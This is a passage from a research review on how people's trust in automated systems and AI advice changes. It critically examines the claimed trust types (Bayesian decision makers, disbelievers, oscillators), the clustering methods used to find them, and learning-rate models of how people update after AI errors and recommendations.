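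Two people who trusted the drone to different degrees could therefore have received different advice at the same house. This complicates comparing the types, because a disbeliever's drone may have behaved somewhat differently from a Bayesian decision maker's. The surveillance experiments do not have this problem because their drones' performance did not depend on anyone's trust.

Bhat and colleagues found the same three types of people and used Guo and Yang's terms for them, but did not report how many people were of each type.

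The groups still differed when participants answered two trust questionnaires after the last house. On a questionnaire by Muir and Moray, Bayesian decision makers reported the most trust, followed by oscillators and then disbelievers, and every pair of groups differed significantly. On one by Lyons and Guznov, Bayesian decision makers again reported more trust than either of the other groups, but oscillators and disbelievers did not differ significantly. The researchers had used people's trust ratings to form the groups, so some difference was expected. The questionnaire results mainly confirm that people's answers after the task agreed with the ratings they gave during it.

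### A larger sample and a less reliable detector

The largest of the three studies, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2026), had 130 participants. An earlier conference paper by Chung and Yang, *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics*, describes the same people and explains the task in detail. None of the participants had used the simulation or taken part in a similar study before. They earned $20 plus a performance bonus of $2.50 to $10.

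The task closely resembled the one in the 2017 experiment. On each of 100 ten-second trials, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle close to a crosshair in the middle of the screen, and also reported whether a person was hiding in any of four photographs from the drones. The circle and the photographs were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time.

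An automatic detector examined the photographs first. At the start of the trial, it gave either a red "Danger" alert or a green "Clear" signal, each with a spoken version. Participants could act on the signal immediately, by pressing a joystick button after "Danger" or doing nothing after "Clear", or they could switch to the photographs and judge for themselves. After each trial, they marked their trust on a line from no trust to absolute trust.

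Chung and Yang randomly assigned participants to a detector that was right in 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% or 70% of trials. These rates are close together, but the published counts of hits and errors show large differences in how reliable the two signals were.

| Reliability | Trials with a threat | "Danger" alerts that were right | "Clear" signals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 8 of 44 (18%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
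| 64% | 20 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |
| 66% | 30 | 24 of 52 (46%) | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| 68% | 40 | 32 of 56 (57%) | 36 of 44 (82%) |
| 70% | 50 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The detector was in fact equally sensitive in all five conditions. It caught 80% of the threats, and it raised a false alarm on 40% of the trials without one. Only the number of threats changed, which gives

reliability = 0.8 × share of trials with a threat + 0.6 × share without

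In the 62% condition, more than four in five alerts were false, but a "Clear" signal was almost always right. A participant could reasonably have trusted the "Clear" signals and doubted the alerts, but had only one line on which to mark their trust. Two people who gave the same rating may have been thinking mainly of different signals.

The practice session may also have made some people wary. It included eight trials with the detector, two for each of the four possible results, so the detector was wrong half the time. Chung and Yang told participants that these trials were only an illustration and that the detector's reliability would differ in the experiment.

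They then fitted the Beta model to each person's ratings and applied k-means clustering separately within each of the five conditions. The elbow rule again indicated three groups. Across all conditions, there were 91 Bayesian decision makers (70% of participants), 25 disbelievers (19%) and 14 oscillators (11%).

Grouping people within each condition has an advantage over Guo and Yang's method, because it compares a disbeliever only with people who had an equally reliable detector. It also makes one of the results less informative. Chung and Yang found no significant link between a person's type and the detector's reliability, but this is weak evidence that the types have little to do with the machine. They looked for a low-trust group in every condition, however much people in that condition trusted the detector in general, and the detector's reliability varied by only 8 percentage points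 across conditions. A detector that was right 95% of the time might well have had fewer disbelievers.

Chung and Yang regard the similarity to the earlier results as evidence that the three types generalise. The procedure did give similar groups in a sample more than three times as large as Guo and Yang's. This is weaker evidence about people in general, because the task, the scores and the participants' ages were much the same in both studies.

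### What the groups did with the detector

Chung and Yang grouped people by their trust ratings alone, so any difference in behaviour between the groups is a finding rather than a product of how the groups were formed. They recorded how often each person followed the detector without looking at the photographs (blind following, which is reliance in the strict sense) and how often the person switched displays to cross-check it.

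| | Number of people | Share of trials followed blindly | Share of trials cross-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The two shares add up to a little less than 1 in each group. On the remaining trials, people presumably neither looked at the photographs nor did what the detector's signal called for, for example because they failed to press the button in time.

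Disbelievers gave the detector low ratings and also relied on it less, following it blindly less than half as often as the other groups did. They still relied on it in almost one trial in five. The Bayesian decision makers also checked the photographs often, in about half of the trials.

The disbelievers lost points on the joystick task because they checked so often. Every trial began on the tracking display and the alert was audible, so participants who followed the detector blindly could watch the circle throughout, while those who checked had to look away. If looking through four photographs took three seconds, the circle drifted unwatched for almost a third of the trial and then had to be brought back to the centre. The tracking result depended on the circle's average distance from the centre over the full ten seconds, so each check was likely to make it worse.

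The disbelievers did not make up for this in threat detection, where the groups' scores did not differ significantly. They checked about 27 more trials in every 100 than Bayesian decision makers did, but a rough calculation suggests that most of these extra checks could not have improved detection. The detector was wrong in 30 to 38 trials out of 100, depending on the condition. If it was wrong at the same rate on the extra trials they checked, only eight to ten of those checks gave the person a chance to correct an error. The other 17 to 19 confirmed a correct signal and took time away from tracking.

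Checking could also slow people down, because someone who looks through the photographs before pressing the button responds later than someone who presses it as soon as the alert sounds. Chung and Yang assessed detection by speed as well as accuracy, so slower responses may have partly cancelled any gains in accuracy. The study also had only 25 disbelievers, so it could have missed a modest improvement in detection from their extra checks.

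After the last trial, participants rated their overall trust in the detector, their satisfaction with it, how well they understood it, and their confidence in their own performance. The groups also differed significantly in these ratings. The difference in trust is the least surprising, for the same reason as in the house-search study.

Although their trust ratings were unstable, oscillators followed the detector blindly about as often on average as Bayesian decision makers did (40% of trials against 42%). These averages do not show whether an oscillator's behaviour changed with their trust. Someone who followed the detector blindly through every run of successes and checked everything after a failure could have the same average as someone who checked two or three trials in every five throughout. The group's averages are also rather uncertain, because the 14 oscillators were spread over five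 conditions, with fewer than three per condition on average.

After searching the last house, Bhat and colleagues' participants answered five workload questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Oscillators reported significantly more frustration than Bayesian decision makers (p = 0.025). Frustration with the drone's mistakes may have led people to mark their trust down sharply each time, or being unable to work out when to believe the drone may have made the task more frustrating. The researchers asked about frustration only at the end, so they could not tell which came first. The result could also be due to chance, because frustration was the only one of the five questions for which they report a difference. The comparison across all three groups gave p = 0.023, and a strict correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01.

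## Other groupings, and whether the types are real

Researchers outside Yang's group have also sorted people by how they trust automation, using different data and methods, and arrived at two to five groups. The boundaries between groups will differ when the methods measure different things. But if the population really contains a few distinct types, some of the same groups should appear across studies.

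### More trusting and less trusting people

McMahon, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation*, studied people using an automated decision aid on a reconnaissance mission. They used Markov models, which treat trust as a hidden state that changes from one step to the next with certain probabilities. Researchers infer that state from things they can observe, such as whether the person follows the aid's advice. Two models described the sample best, one for a more trusting group the researchers called followers and one for a less trusting group they called preservers. They concluded that separate rules for how much information the aid should show would calibrate people's trust better than a single rule for everyone.

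In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) also found two groups, this time in trust ratings. Kumar Akash worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent. The 239 participants, all in the United States, watched a recording of a simulated self-driving car passing through ten intersections. Normally the car began to brake smoothly more than 60 metres before the stop line. When it performed badly, it braked hard less than 25 metres from the line. Participants rated their trust after each intersection and could press the space bar whenever they felt unsafe and wanted to take over.

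Liu and colleagues excluded people who seemed to have left the study's full-screen window, people with missing answers, and people whose car made no errors or made them only at the end. They calculated twelve numbers for each of the remaining 138 people. Three measured how fast trust changed before the first error, right after an error, and during recovery. The other nine measured the level of trust at the start and its average at various kinds of intersection, such as those with pedestrians. They condensed the twelve numbers into three, which preserved about 72% of the variation, and applied k-means clustering.

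This gave 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" participants. The skeptical ones started with less trust, lost it faster after an error, and still trusted the car less during recovery. Low initial trust and a strong reaction to errors therefore went together in this experiment, whereas in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, propensity to trust had no significant effect on how much each error changed trust. However, the speed of the fall was one of the twelve numbers used to form the groups, so the groups were likely to differ on it somewhat.

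Liu and colleagues then trained a separate prediction model for each group. The mean squared error of the trust predictions was about 30% lower than with one model for everyone. Dividing people by age, gender or driving style helped far less, with results ranging from an 11% improvement to a 2% deterioration. But the researchers had assigned people to groups using ratings from the whole drive, including the ratings the models then had to predict. They suggest that a short period of use would be enough to place a new driver in a group, but they did not test this.

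A 30% improvement can also occur without two distinct kinds of driver. Suppose people's average trust is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Predicting 50 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 833. Predicting 25 for the lower half and 75 for the upper half reduces the error to 208, a drop of 75%.

### Grouping people by how their trust changes

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, grouped people by how their trust moved instead of how high it was. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants decided how far the robots should spread out, since a wide formation moved faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Meanwhile they solved subtraction problems and reported every rise or fall in their trust, in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers modelled each person's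 trust with the rule

next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + G

Recent performance is how fast the robots have lately been finding survivors compared with their longer-term rate. Each person has one set of A, B and G for periods of good performance and another for periods of bad, so trust can fall and rise at different speeds.

Williams and colleagues applied k-means clustering to each person's two values of A. They called 59% of participants ambivalent, because their trust carried over from moment to moment about equally well in good and bad periods. Another 33% were pessimistic, meaning quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. The optimistic group, with the reverse pattern, was only 8%, or about four people. They chose three groups because larger numbers produced groups with a single member, which is a sensible way to get usable groups but little evidence of how many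 types there are.

The grouping also left out B, the number that measures how strongly performance affects trust. In the pessimistic group's fitted model, B is negative, so worse performance slightly raises trust, all else being equal. This is hard to reconcile with the group's name. Participants in that group may have been responding to something other than the rate at which the robots found survivors.

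Sorting people by a fixed rule avoids some of these difficulties. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an essay with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. Participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7 before they started and after each exchange. The researchers estimated that a change had to be at least 2.04 points to be distinguished from random variation in the ratings with 95% confidence, and they rounded this to 2. They then sorted participants by whether their trust had changed by at least 2 points.

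Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants and rose for 15.6%. For another 5.3%, trust fell by at least two points and then recovered, and for 1.7% it rose by at least two points and then fell back. Only three people (1.0%) ended with trust at least two points lower than when they began.

Much of this stability may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 6 or 7 cannot rise by two points, and the stable group started at 6.0 on average, compared with 4.0 for the people whose trust rose. Participants could also see their previous rating when giving a new one, which may have encouraged them to repeat it. They had fewer than five exchanges on average, too few to distinguish a person whose trust keeps swinging from one whose trust dipped once. The researchers did not plant errors or tell participants when the model was wrong, so these groups describe trust during ordinary use rather than reactions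 to known mistakes.

### What recurs

| Study | Basis for the groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang; Bhat and colleagues; Chung and Yang | Average log trust and the Beta model's prediction error | Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers, oscillators (70%, 19% and 11% in Chung and Yang's sample) |
| McMahon and colleagues | Markov models | Followers, preservers |
| Liu and colleagues | Twelve measures of the level and speed of trust | Confident (74%), skeptical (26%) |
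| Williams and colleagues | How trust carries over in good and bad periods | Ambivalent (59%), pessimistic (33%), optimistic (8%) |
| Park and colleagues | Changes of at least two points out of seven | Stable (77%), rising (16%), three smaller groups (8% together) |

A less trusting minority appears in most of these studies. The clearest exception is the study by Park and colleagues, who sorted people only by changes in trust and so could not distinguish steady low trust from steady high trust. The minority's share ranges from 19% to 33%, but some variation is expected because the tasks differed so much.

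Oscillators appear as a separate group only in the three studies from Yang's laboratory, which are also the only ones in the table that used prediction error to form groups. Other teams also observed unstable trust. Liu and colleagues found that the skeptical group's trust was more volatile than the confident group's. They describe some participants whose low initial trust grew while the car drove well and fell drastically after an error, and a few whose trust stayed low throughout. Guo and Yang's procedure would probably classify those whose trust stayed low as disbelievers, and might classify some of the others as oscillators. When a study uses only two groups, both kinds are likely to end up among the skeptics.

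The number of groups also depends on what researchers measure. Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, divided 24 recruits into four groups by their personality and attitudes before they used a driving simulator. The groups averaged only six people each.

### How a continuum can look like three groups

Trust in automation may vary continuously, as height does, with many people in the middle, fewer at the ends, and no natural place to draw a line. K-means clustering would divide even such a population into groups, so the argument for three types depends on the method for choosing the number of groups.

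The elbow rule, which all three studies from Yang's laboratory used, is weak evidence here. Suppose people are spread evenly along a line from the least to the most trusting. If the total squared distance between people and the centre of their group is 100 with one group, then with k groups it is

total = 100 / k²

The totals for one to five groups are 100, 25, 11, 6 and 4. On a graph, they drop steeply at first and then level off, with something like an elbow at two or three groups, even though the population has no groups.

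Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, makes the same objection more generally. He compared several formal versions of the elbow rule on artificial data. All of them found the right number of groups when there were a few well-separated ones, but all failed when the points were spread evenly. Schubert argues that a sound method must allow for the drop that random data would produce and be able to conclude that there is only one group.

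The silhouette score doesn't solve this problem, because it can't be calculated for a single group. Liu and colleagues tried two to six groups and chose two, which had the highest average score, 0.45. People spread evenly along a line and split in the middle would have an average score of about 0.63. That figure isn't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues grouped people on three numbers, and an even spread in three dimensions would score lower. Still, a score of 0.45 is not enough to show a gap between confident and skeptical drivers.

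One better test, the gap statistic, compares the drop in the total distance with the drop expected from data that have no groups. *The elbow statistic* (2026) reports that one version of it correctly chose a single group in 99 of 100 artificial datasets whose points were spread evenly in two dimensions. Guo and Yang's procedure also places people in two dimensions, so a similar check on their data would be straightforward. A result of one group would not be conclusive, because the same version did much worse on data with real but overlapping groups. Small samples make it harder to tell whether groups are real, and Chung and Yang's five separate analyses had only about 26 people each.

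The limits of the rating scale may also help to create the three types. Someone whose trust is always near zero has little room to swing. If a person's average trust is m, on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their ratings can't exceed

√(m × (1 − m))

On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.50 for a person with average trust of 0.50 but only 0.14 for a person with average trust of 0.02. Large swings in trust, and therefore large prediction errors, are possible mainly in the middle of the scale. On a chart of average trust against prediction error, even a smoothly varying population would tend to fill a shape with three corners: low trust with small errors, high trust with small errors, and intermediate trust with large errors. These corners resemble the disbelievers, the Bayesian decision makers and the oscillators, respectively.

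### What an oscillator's swings could mean

The studies define oscillators by the Beta model's failure to predict their ratings, and a model can fail for several reasons.

Their trust may really swing. If so, their ratings should fall more than other people's after the system fails and rise more after it succeeds.

They may also use the rating slider carelessly. If someone drags it to roughly the right place after each of 100 trials, their ratings will jump around even when their trust doesn't change. The ratings would fall about as often after successes as after failures. Careless ratings would not affect behaviour, which fits Chung and Yang's finding that oscillators relied on the detector about as often as Bayesian decision makers. However, real swings could also average out to a similar rate.

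Or the Beta model may be wrong for these people. Suppose someone always moves their trust 30% of the way towards the latest outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. From 0.70, a failure takes them to 0.49 and a success to 0.79, whether it is the first trial or the hundredth. Anyone who knew this rule could predict the person's trust perfectly, but the Beta model could not, because its adjustments shrink with experience. Bhat and colleagues concluded from the differences in prediction error that people of different types may need different models. If a model with a constant learning rate fitted the oscillators well, they would be people who give recent events a lot of weight, and "oscillator" would be a misleading name for them.

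The explanation matters in practice because seeing the system's long-run record might help a person whose trust swings with each outcome, but it would do nothing for someone who is bored with the slider. The published groupings can't separate these two kinds of people, and the group may well contain both.

### What the two scores leave out

Disbelievers are easier to interpret, but they may not differ from Bayesian decision makers in how they learn. The Beta model fit both groups similarly well, with an average error of 0.064 for disbelievers and 0.057 for Bayesian decision makers, so the main difference is their level of trust. A single scale from low to high trust could describe that difference without dividing people into types.

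In Chung and Yang's averages, disbelievers give much heavier weight to failures, which suggests that they may be a distinct type, but a few extreme people can dominate those averages. When a person's trust barely changes, many combinations of starting values and weights also produce almost the same curve, so a typical disbeliever's ratings contain little information about the weights.

Neither average log trust nor prediction error measures how a person reacts to an error by the automation. Suppose Dina and Emil use a system that is right 70% of the time, and both follow the Beta model exactly, with success and failure weights of 1. Dina starts with α₀ = 70 and β₀ = 30, and Emil with α₀ = 7 and β₀ = 3, so both begin with trust of 0.70 and stay near it on average. If the first trial is a failure, Dina's trust falls by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, while Emil's falls by 6.4, about nine times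 as much. Yet their average log trust over 100 trials will be almost the same, and the model predicts both perfectly, so the procedure would call both Bayesian decision makers.

That group made up 70% of Chung and Yang's sample, so understanding how people differ in their reactions to errors requires looking at differences within it as well as between groups.

### The evidence in favour of the types

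Yang's laboratory found the three types in three samples, using two kinds of task and detectors with reliabilities from 62% to 90%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce much the same pattern three times. But people might still vary along a continuum, because the same procedure applied to a similar continuum would also produce similar groups each time.

The groups also differed in behaviour that the researchers had not used to form them. In Chung and Yang's study, disbelievers relied on the detector less than half as often as Bayesian decision makers did. This is good evidence that low trust ratings reflect low trust rather than just a habit of marking the left end of a line. It is weaker evidence that disbelievers are a separate type, since people at the low end of a continuous scale would also rely on the detector less. Stronger evidence would be reliance that hardly varied with trust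 within each group but changed abruptly at the border between them.

Groups can be useful even when there are no natural boundaries between them. Clothing manufacturers sell small, medium and large shirts although people's bodies vary continuously. Liu and colleagues and Williams and colleagues defend their groups mainly on practical grounds. One model for everyone ignores individual differences, while a personal model needs many ratings from each new user. A system with two or three ready-made models only has to work out which one suits the user best.

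Williams and colleagues tested this idea by fitting models to participants' first session and using them to predict trust in the second. Each group's model had a lower maximum error than the model for the whole population. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the maximum was even lower than for models fitted to each individual. The researchers think some people responded differently in the second session, so the individual models had captured details that did not last. But they probably tested each group's model only on its own members, and the worst error among about four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 51, even if the model is no better.

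### How to settle the question

The most informative study would test the same people again, on another day and with another system. None of the three studies from Yang's laboratory did this. The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closest, but its two sessions used the same task, with only a 30-second rest and a short questionnaire between them. The researchers also didn't report how many people would have stayed in the same group in both sessions. The labels would describe only how people behaved in one session if the same person were an oscillator with a threat detector one day and a Bayesian decision maker with a navigation app on another.

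A retest would need a suitable benchmark, because most people belong to one group. If the labels were completely random but kept the shares in Chung and Yang's sample, the proportion of people who received the same label twice would be

0.70² + 0.19² + 0.11² = 0.54

Agreement of 60% would be only slightly better than chance. The retest should also check whether average trust alone is stable, because a stable average could keep many disbelievers in their group even if nothing else about them stayed the same.

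Researchers could also compare a model with types to a continuous model. A model with types gives each person one of three sets of values for the starting totals and weights, perhaps with some variation around each set, while a continuous model lets the values vary smoothly from person to person. A fair comparison would test which model better predicts the ratings of people whose data were not used to build it. Guo and Yang's prediction method is continuous in this sense because it uses a single prior for everyone, so its accuracy does not depend on there being three types.

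The reaction to an error also needs a score of its own. The simplest is the average change in a person's trust after a failure. Because people with high trust have further to fall, a better version might divide each loss by the trust the person had just before it:

relative loss = (trust before − trust after) / trust before

A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 would then both count as a 10% loss. The score would be unreliable for people whose trust is close to zero, because even a tiny slider movement would be a large fraction of their trust.

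Measuring such scores reliably requires many failures per person. If a person's ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, the difference between two ratings has a random error of about 7 points. That is more than the 4 or so points that people typically lost after a failure in the memory experiment. Averaging over 36 failures reduces the error to about 1.2 points. Participants with the 90% reliable aid saw only 4 failures, which would reduce the error only to about 3.5 points, so their individual scores would be mostly noise.

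Chung and Yang's participants each experienced between 30 and 38 failures. Researchers could use the existing trust ratings to score each person's trust loss separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered failures, then check whether the people who lose the most trust on one set also lose the most on the other.

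## Experiments on learning from AI advice

Researchers can measure how strongly a person reacts to errors, without sorting people into types, by fitting a learning model to the person's answers. The model's learning rate is how far the person moves a belief in response to one surprising outcome. Most of these experiments come from cognitive science and economics, and they usually ask people what they expect of an AI or what they think of its advice, rather than how much they trust it.

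### An AI whose confidence misleads

AI systems often state how confident they are in an answer, and that confidence can be systematically too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, the cognitive scientists ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. On each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out, earning one cent for each correct judgement.

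The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking carefully did not help. The AI was right half the time, so always answering "right" did not help either. Participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of that relationship.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
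|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of the answers correctly in any version. People came fairly close to that in the first three versions. In the reversed version they started below chance, because they took high confidence as a sign that an answer was correct, and many never fully recovered.

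### Baseline trust, sensitivity and learning rates

Li and Steyvers described each person's judgements with a model that uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model is

log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Baseline trust determines how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right when it states 50% confidence. Sensitivity is how much this expectation depends on the stated confidence. Someone with a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with a sensitivity of 0 ignores the stated confidence, and someone with a negative sensitivity trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

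Both numbers change after each outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

surprise = outcome − expected chance that the AI is right

new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × surprise

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + learning rate × surprise × log-odds of stated confidence

Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a 1972 theory of conditioning. Each person has four learning rates, because baseline trust and sensitivity each change at one rate after right answers and another after wrong ones. These rates stay constant, so the fiftieth error has as much effect as the first if it is equally surprising, unlike in the Beta model.

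On average, participants started with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. If the AI is 90% confident (a log-odds of 2.20), the average participant's log-odds that it is right are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or a probability of 89%. If the AI is then wrong, the surprise is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.

In the overconfident version, the average learning rate for baseline trust after wrong answers is 0.46. A fast learner with this rate lowers baseline trust by 0.46 × 0.89, from 0.60 to 0.19. A hypothetical slow learner with a rate of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.56. If both change their sensitivity at a rate of 0.05, the average in the same group, sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20, from 0.69 to 0.59.

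| | Before the error | Fast learner afterwards | Slow learner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Expected accuracy when the AI is 90% confident | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| Expected accuracy when the AI is 50% confident | 65% | 55% | 64% |
| Expected accuracy when the AI is 10% confident | 29% | 25% | 32% |

After the same error, the fast learner expects answers with a stated confidence of 50% to be correct ten percentage points less often, and the slow learner one point less often. The slow learner also expects the AI's least confident answers to be correct slightly more often than before, because they now give less weight to its stated confidence, whether high or low. A single trust rating can't show that the error lowered some of the slow learner's expectations and raised others.

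### Learning rates that depend on the AI

With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster on average after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). Li and Steyvers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should have had a similar mix of personalities. A strong reaction to failure is therefore at least partly a response to the particular AI. A person who weights failures heavily in one experiment may not do so in another, which is a reason for caution about treating a fitted failure weight as a trait.

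Some of the estimates rest on little evidence. In the overconfident version, sensitivity changed at a rate of 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. But wrong answers in that version typically came with a confidence of about 50%, whose log-odds is zero, so sensitivity would hardly have changed whatever the rate. Fifty right-or-wrong judgements per person are also few for estimating six numbers (two starting values and four rates). Li and Steyvers therefore estimated everyone's numbers together, which, like Guo and Yang's prior, makes unusual people look more typical than they are. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's judgements.

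### People who did not learn the reversed pattern

Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 trials. In the reversed version, 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% in the other three. Boredom or carelessness can't explain most of that difference, because it should have affected all four versions about equally. The cutoff is rough, since about one in eight people who guessed at random would pass it and nearly one in four people whose true accuracy was 70% would fail.

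Learners and non-learners both began by assuming that higher AI confidence meant higher accuracy. By the last trial, learners' average sensitivity to the AI's confidence was −2.15, so they had come to treat higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. Non-learners averaged 0.01, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not discovered that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

Learners changed their sensitivity to the AI's confidence faster than non-learners did. After right answers, the learning rate was 0.14 for learners and 0.04 for non-learners. After wrong answers, the rates were 0.50 and 0.015, a more than thirtyfold difference. The groups' learning rates for baseline trust were similar. Non-learners therefore adjusted their general opinion of the AI after its mistakes about as readily as learners did, but they hardly revised what they thought its confidence meant.

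This describes the difference more than it explains it. People could do well in the reversed version only by making their sensitivity negative, and the model can reproduce that only with a fairly high learning rate, so some gap between the groups was inevitable. The gap didn't extend to baseline trust, which is more informative. Each person encountered only one AI, so it is unknown whether the same people would also be slow to learn about a different one.

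### How much weight people give to a recommendation

Economists have studied a related difference between people, in how far they move their opinions towards an AI's. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Matthew Kovach, Daniel Martin and Gerelt Tserenjigmid showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. For each one, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice. Participants never learned anyone's true age, so the experiment measures how much weight they gave the advice, not how their trust changed after they saw an error.

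Kovach and colleagues tested four properties of the revisions, for the whole sample and for each person.

| Property | Meaning | Share of people who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | On average, revisions don't go against the recommendation | 100.0% |
| Monotonicity | People with a higher first estimate also end with a higher one, given the same recommendation | 97.3% |
| Reactionary updating | The more the recommendation contradicts the first estimate, the larger the revision, or at least it is no smaller | 99.7% |
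| Threshold updating | Beyond some point, people who already agree with the AI don't revise at all | 46.7% |

Only 44.3% of people passed all four tests, and another 55.2% failed exactly one. The first three tests were easy to pass because a person failed only if their answers violated the property by a statistically significant margin. Someone who never revised anything would pass all three. The fourth test required positive evidence of a threshold. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that people update in nearly the same way, and some of those who failed the fourth test may just have given noisy answers.

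Across the whole sample, participants revised their estimates too much when the AI flatly contradicted them and too little when they were unsure. The AI recommended "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that the person was over 21 by about 2.75 after that recommendation. A participant who started at 2.5% should move to about 7%, and one who started at 45% to about 69%. Instead, participants who were almost sure that the person was under 21 moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%, while those just below 50% rose by only about 8 points.

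This pattern is a problem for the quasi-Bayesian model, which starts from Bayes' rule but allows people to give too much or too little weight to the advice and to their own first opinion. Even with the best-fitting weights, it predicts small revisions near 0% and 100% and large ones in the middle. It captured 42% of the predictable variation in the revised beliefs, while the competing models all captured over 90%.

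Under one rival model, the contraction rule, people move a fixed share of the way towards a belief typical of the recommendation they receive. Under another, weighted inertial updating, people who already agree with the AI keep their belief, and everyone else moves part of the way to 50%. With the fitted weight of 0.56 on the AI, someone who sees a 10% chance that a person is over 21 and hears "over 21" moves to 0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 50%, or about 32%. A more flexible version replaces 50% with each person's own thresholds.

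The ranking was quite different for individuals. When Kovach and colleagues compared the quasi-Bayesian model with the contraction rule and the simpler inertial rule, it best described 38% of people, more than either of the others. Adding the flexible inertial rule reduced its share to 32%, level with the flexible rule's. The quasi-Bayesian model was therefore the best available description of about a third of people, even though it describes the average revision badly. These shares are no better evidence of separate types of people than clusters are, because everyone has a best-fitting rule. For people who hardly ever revise, the best-fitting rule is also nearly arbitrary, since all the rules can reproduce no change.

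In the sample, 32 people (8.5%) never changed an answer after receiving the AI's advice, another 302 changed fewer than half of their answers, and only 43 changed half or more. Those who never changed an answer were no more accurate than the others. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the advice more often, because the AI was right about 76% of the time, while their own accuracy rose only from 62% to 66% with its help.

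In the flexible inertial rule, the weight given to the AI is the share of the distance to the threshold that a person moves when they disagree with it. This weight averaged 0.34. It was about 0.07 higher among participants who rated the AI's accuracy 20 points higher, and about 0.06 lower among those who were 20 points more confident in their own first estimates. Participants gave these ratings only after the task, so those who had often followed the advice may have inferred from this that it was good. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made no clear difference to how they revised their beliefs.

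### Propensity to trust and the speed of learning

In their experiment with three AI-assisted tasks, Biswas and colleagues found that participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of propensity to trust initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be 8.4 percentage points higher. The difference was 7.3 points after adjusting for participants' knowledge of AI and how much they enjoy thinking hard.

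Two people who score 2 and 4 on that scale would therefore begin about 17 points apart. If each person's initial opinion carries as much weight as ten trials, ideal updating would halve the gap after ten trials. At about half the ideal speed, which was the average in this experiment, they would still be about 12 points apart. Researchers who measure trust only at the end of a short session can thus mistake a difference in starting point for a difference in how people react.

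There is less evidence on whether propensity changes the updating itself. The original study did not report a test of this. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues tested what predicted whether a person's ten reports were best described as not changing at all. Propensity did not predict this (p > .20), nor did knowledge of AI or self-confidence. Similarly, propensity did not predict trial-by-trial changes in trust in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues. However, the reanalysis tested whether people's reported beliefs changed, and propensity could still affect how much they change when they do.

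The outcome itself better predicted whether people changed their reported belief. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they expected. With the size of the surprise held constant, they were also somewhat more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. This is a small piece of evidence that people are sensitive to failure beyond the surprise it causes, although some of the difference may arise because people who already rate the AI near 100% can't go much higher.

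Failing to update was partly a stable habit. People whose reports stayed flat in two of the tasks were more likely to have flat reports in the third, but many had flat reports in only one. The three tasks were different, but people did them all in a single session. Some people never changed their report in any of the 30 trials. Their experience of the AI was no less surprising than other people's, and by the end of a task their estimates were on average 30 points from its true accuracy, compared with 21 for everyone else.

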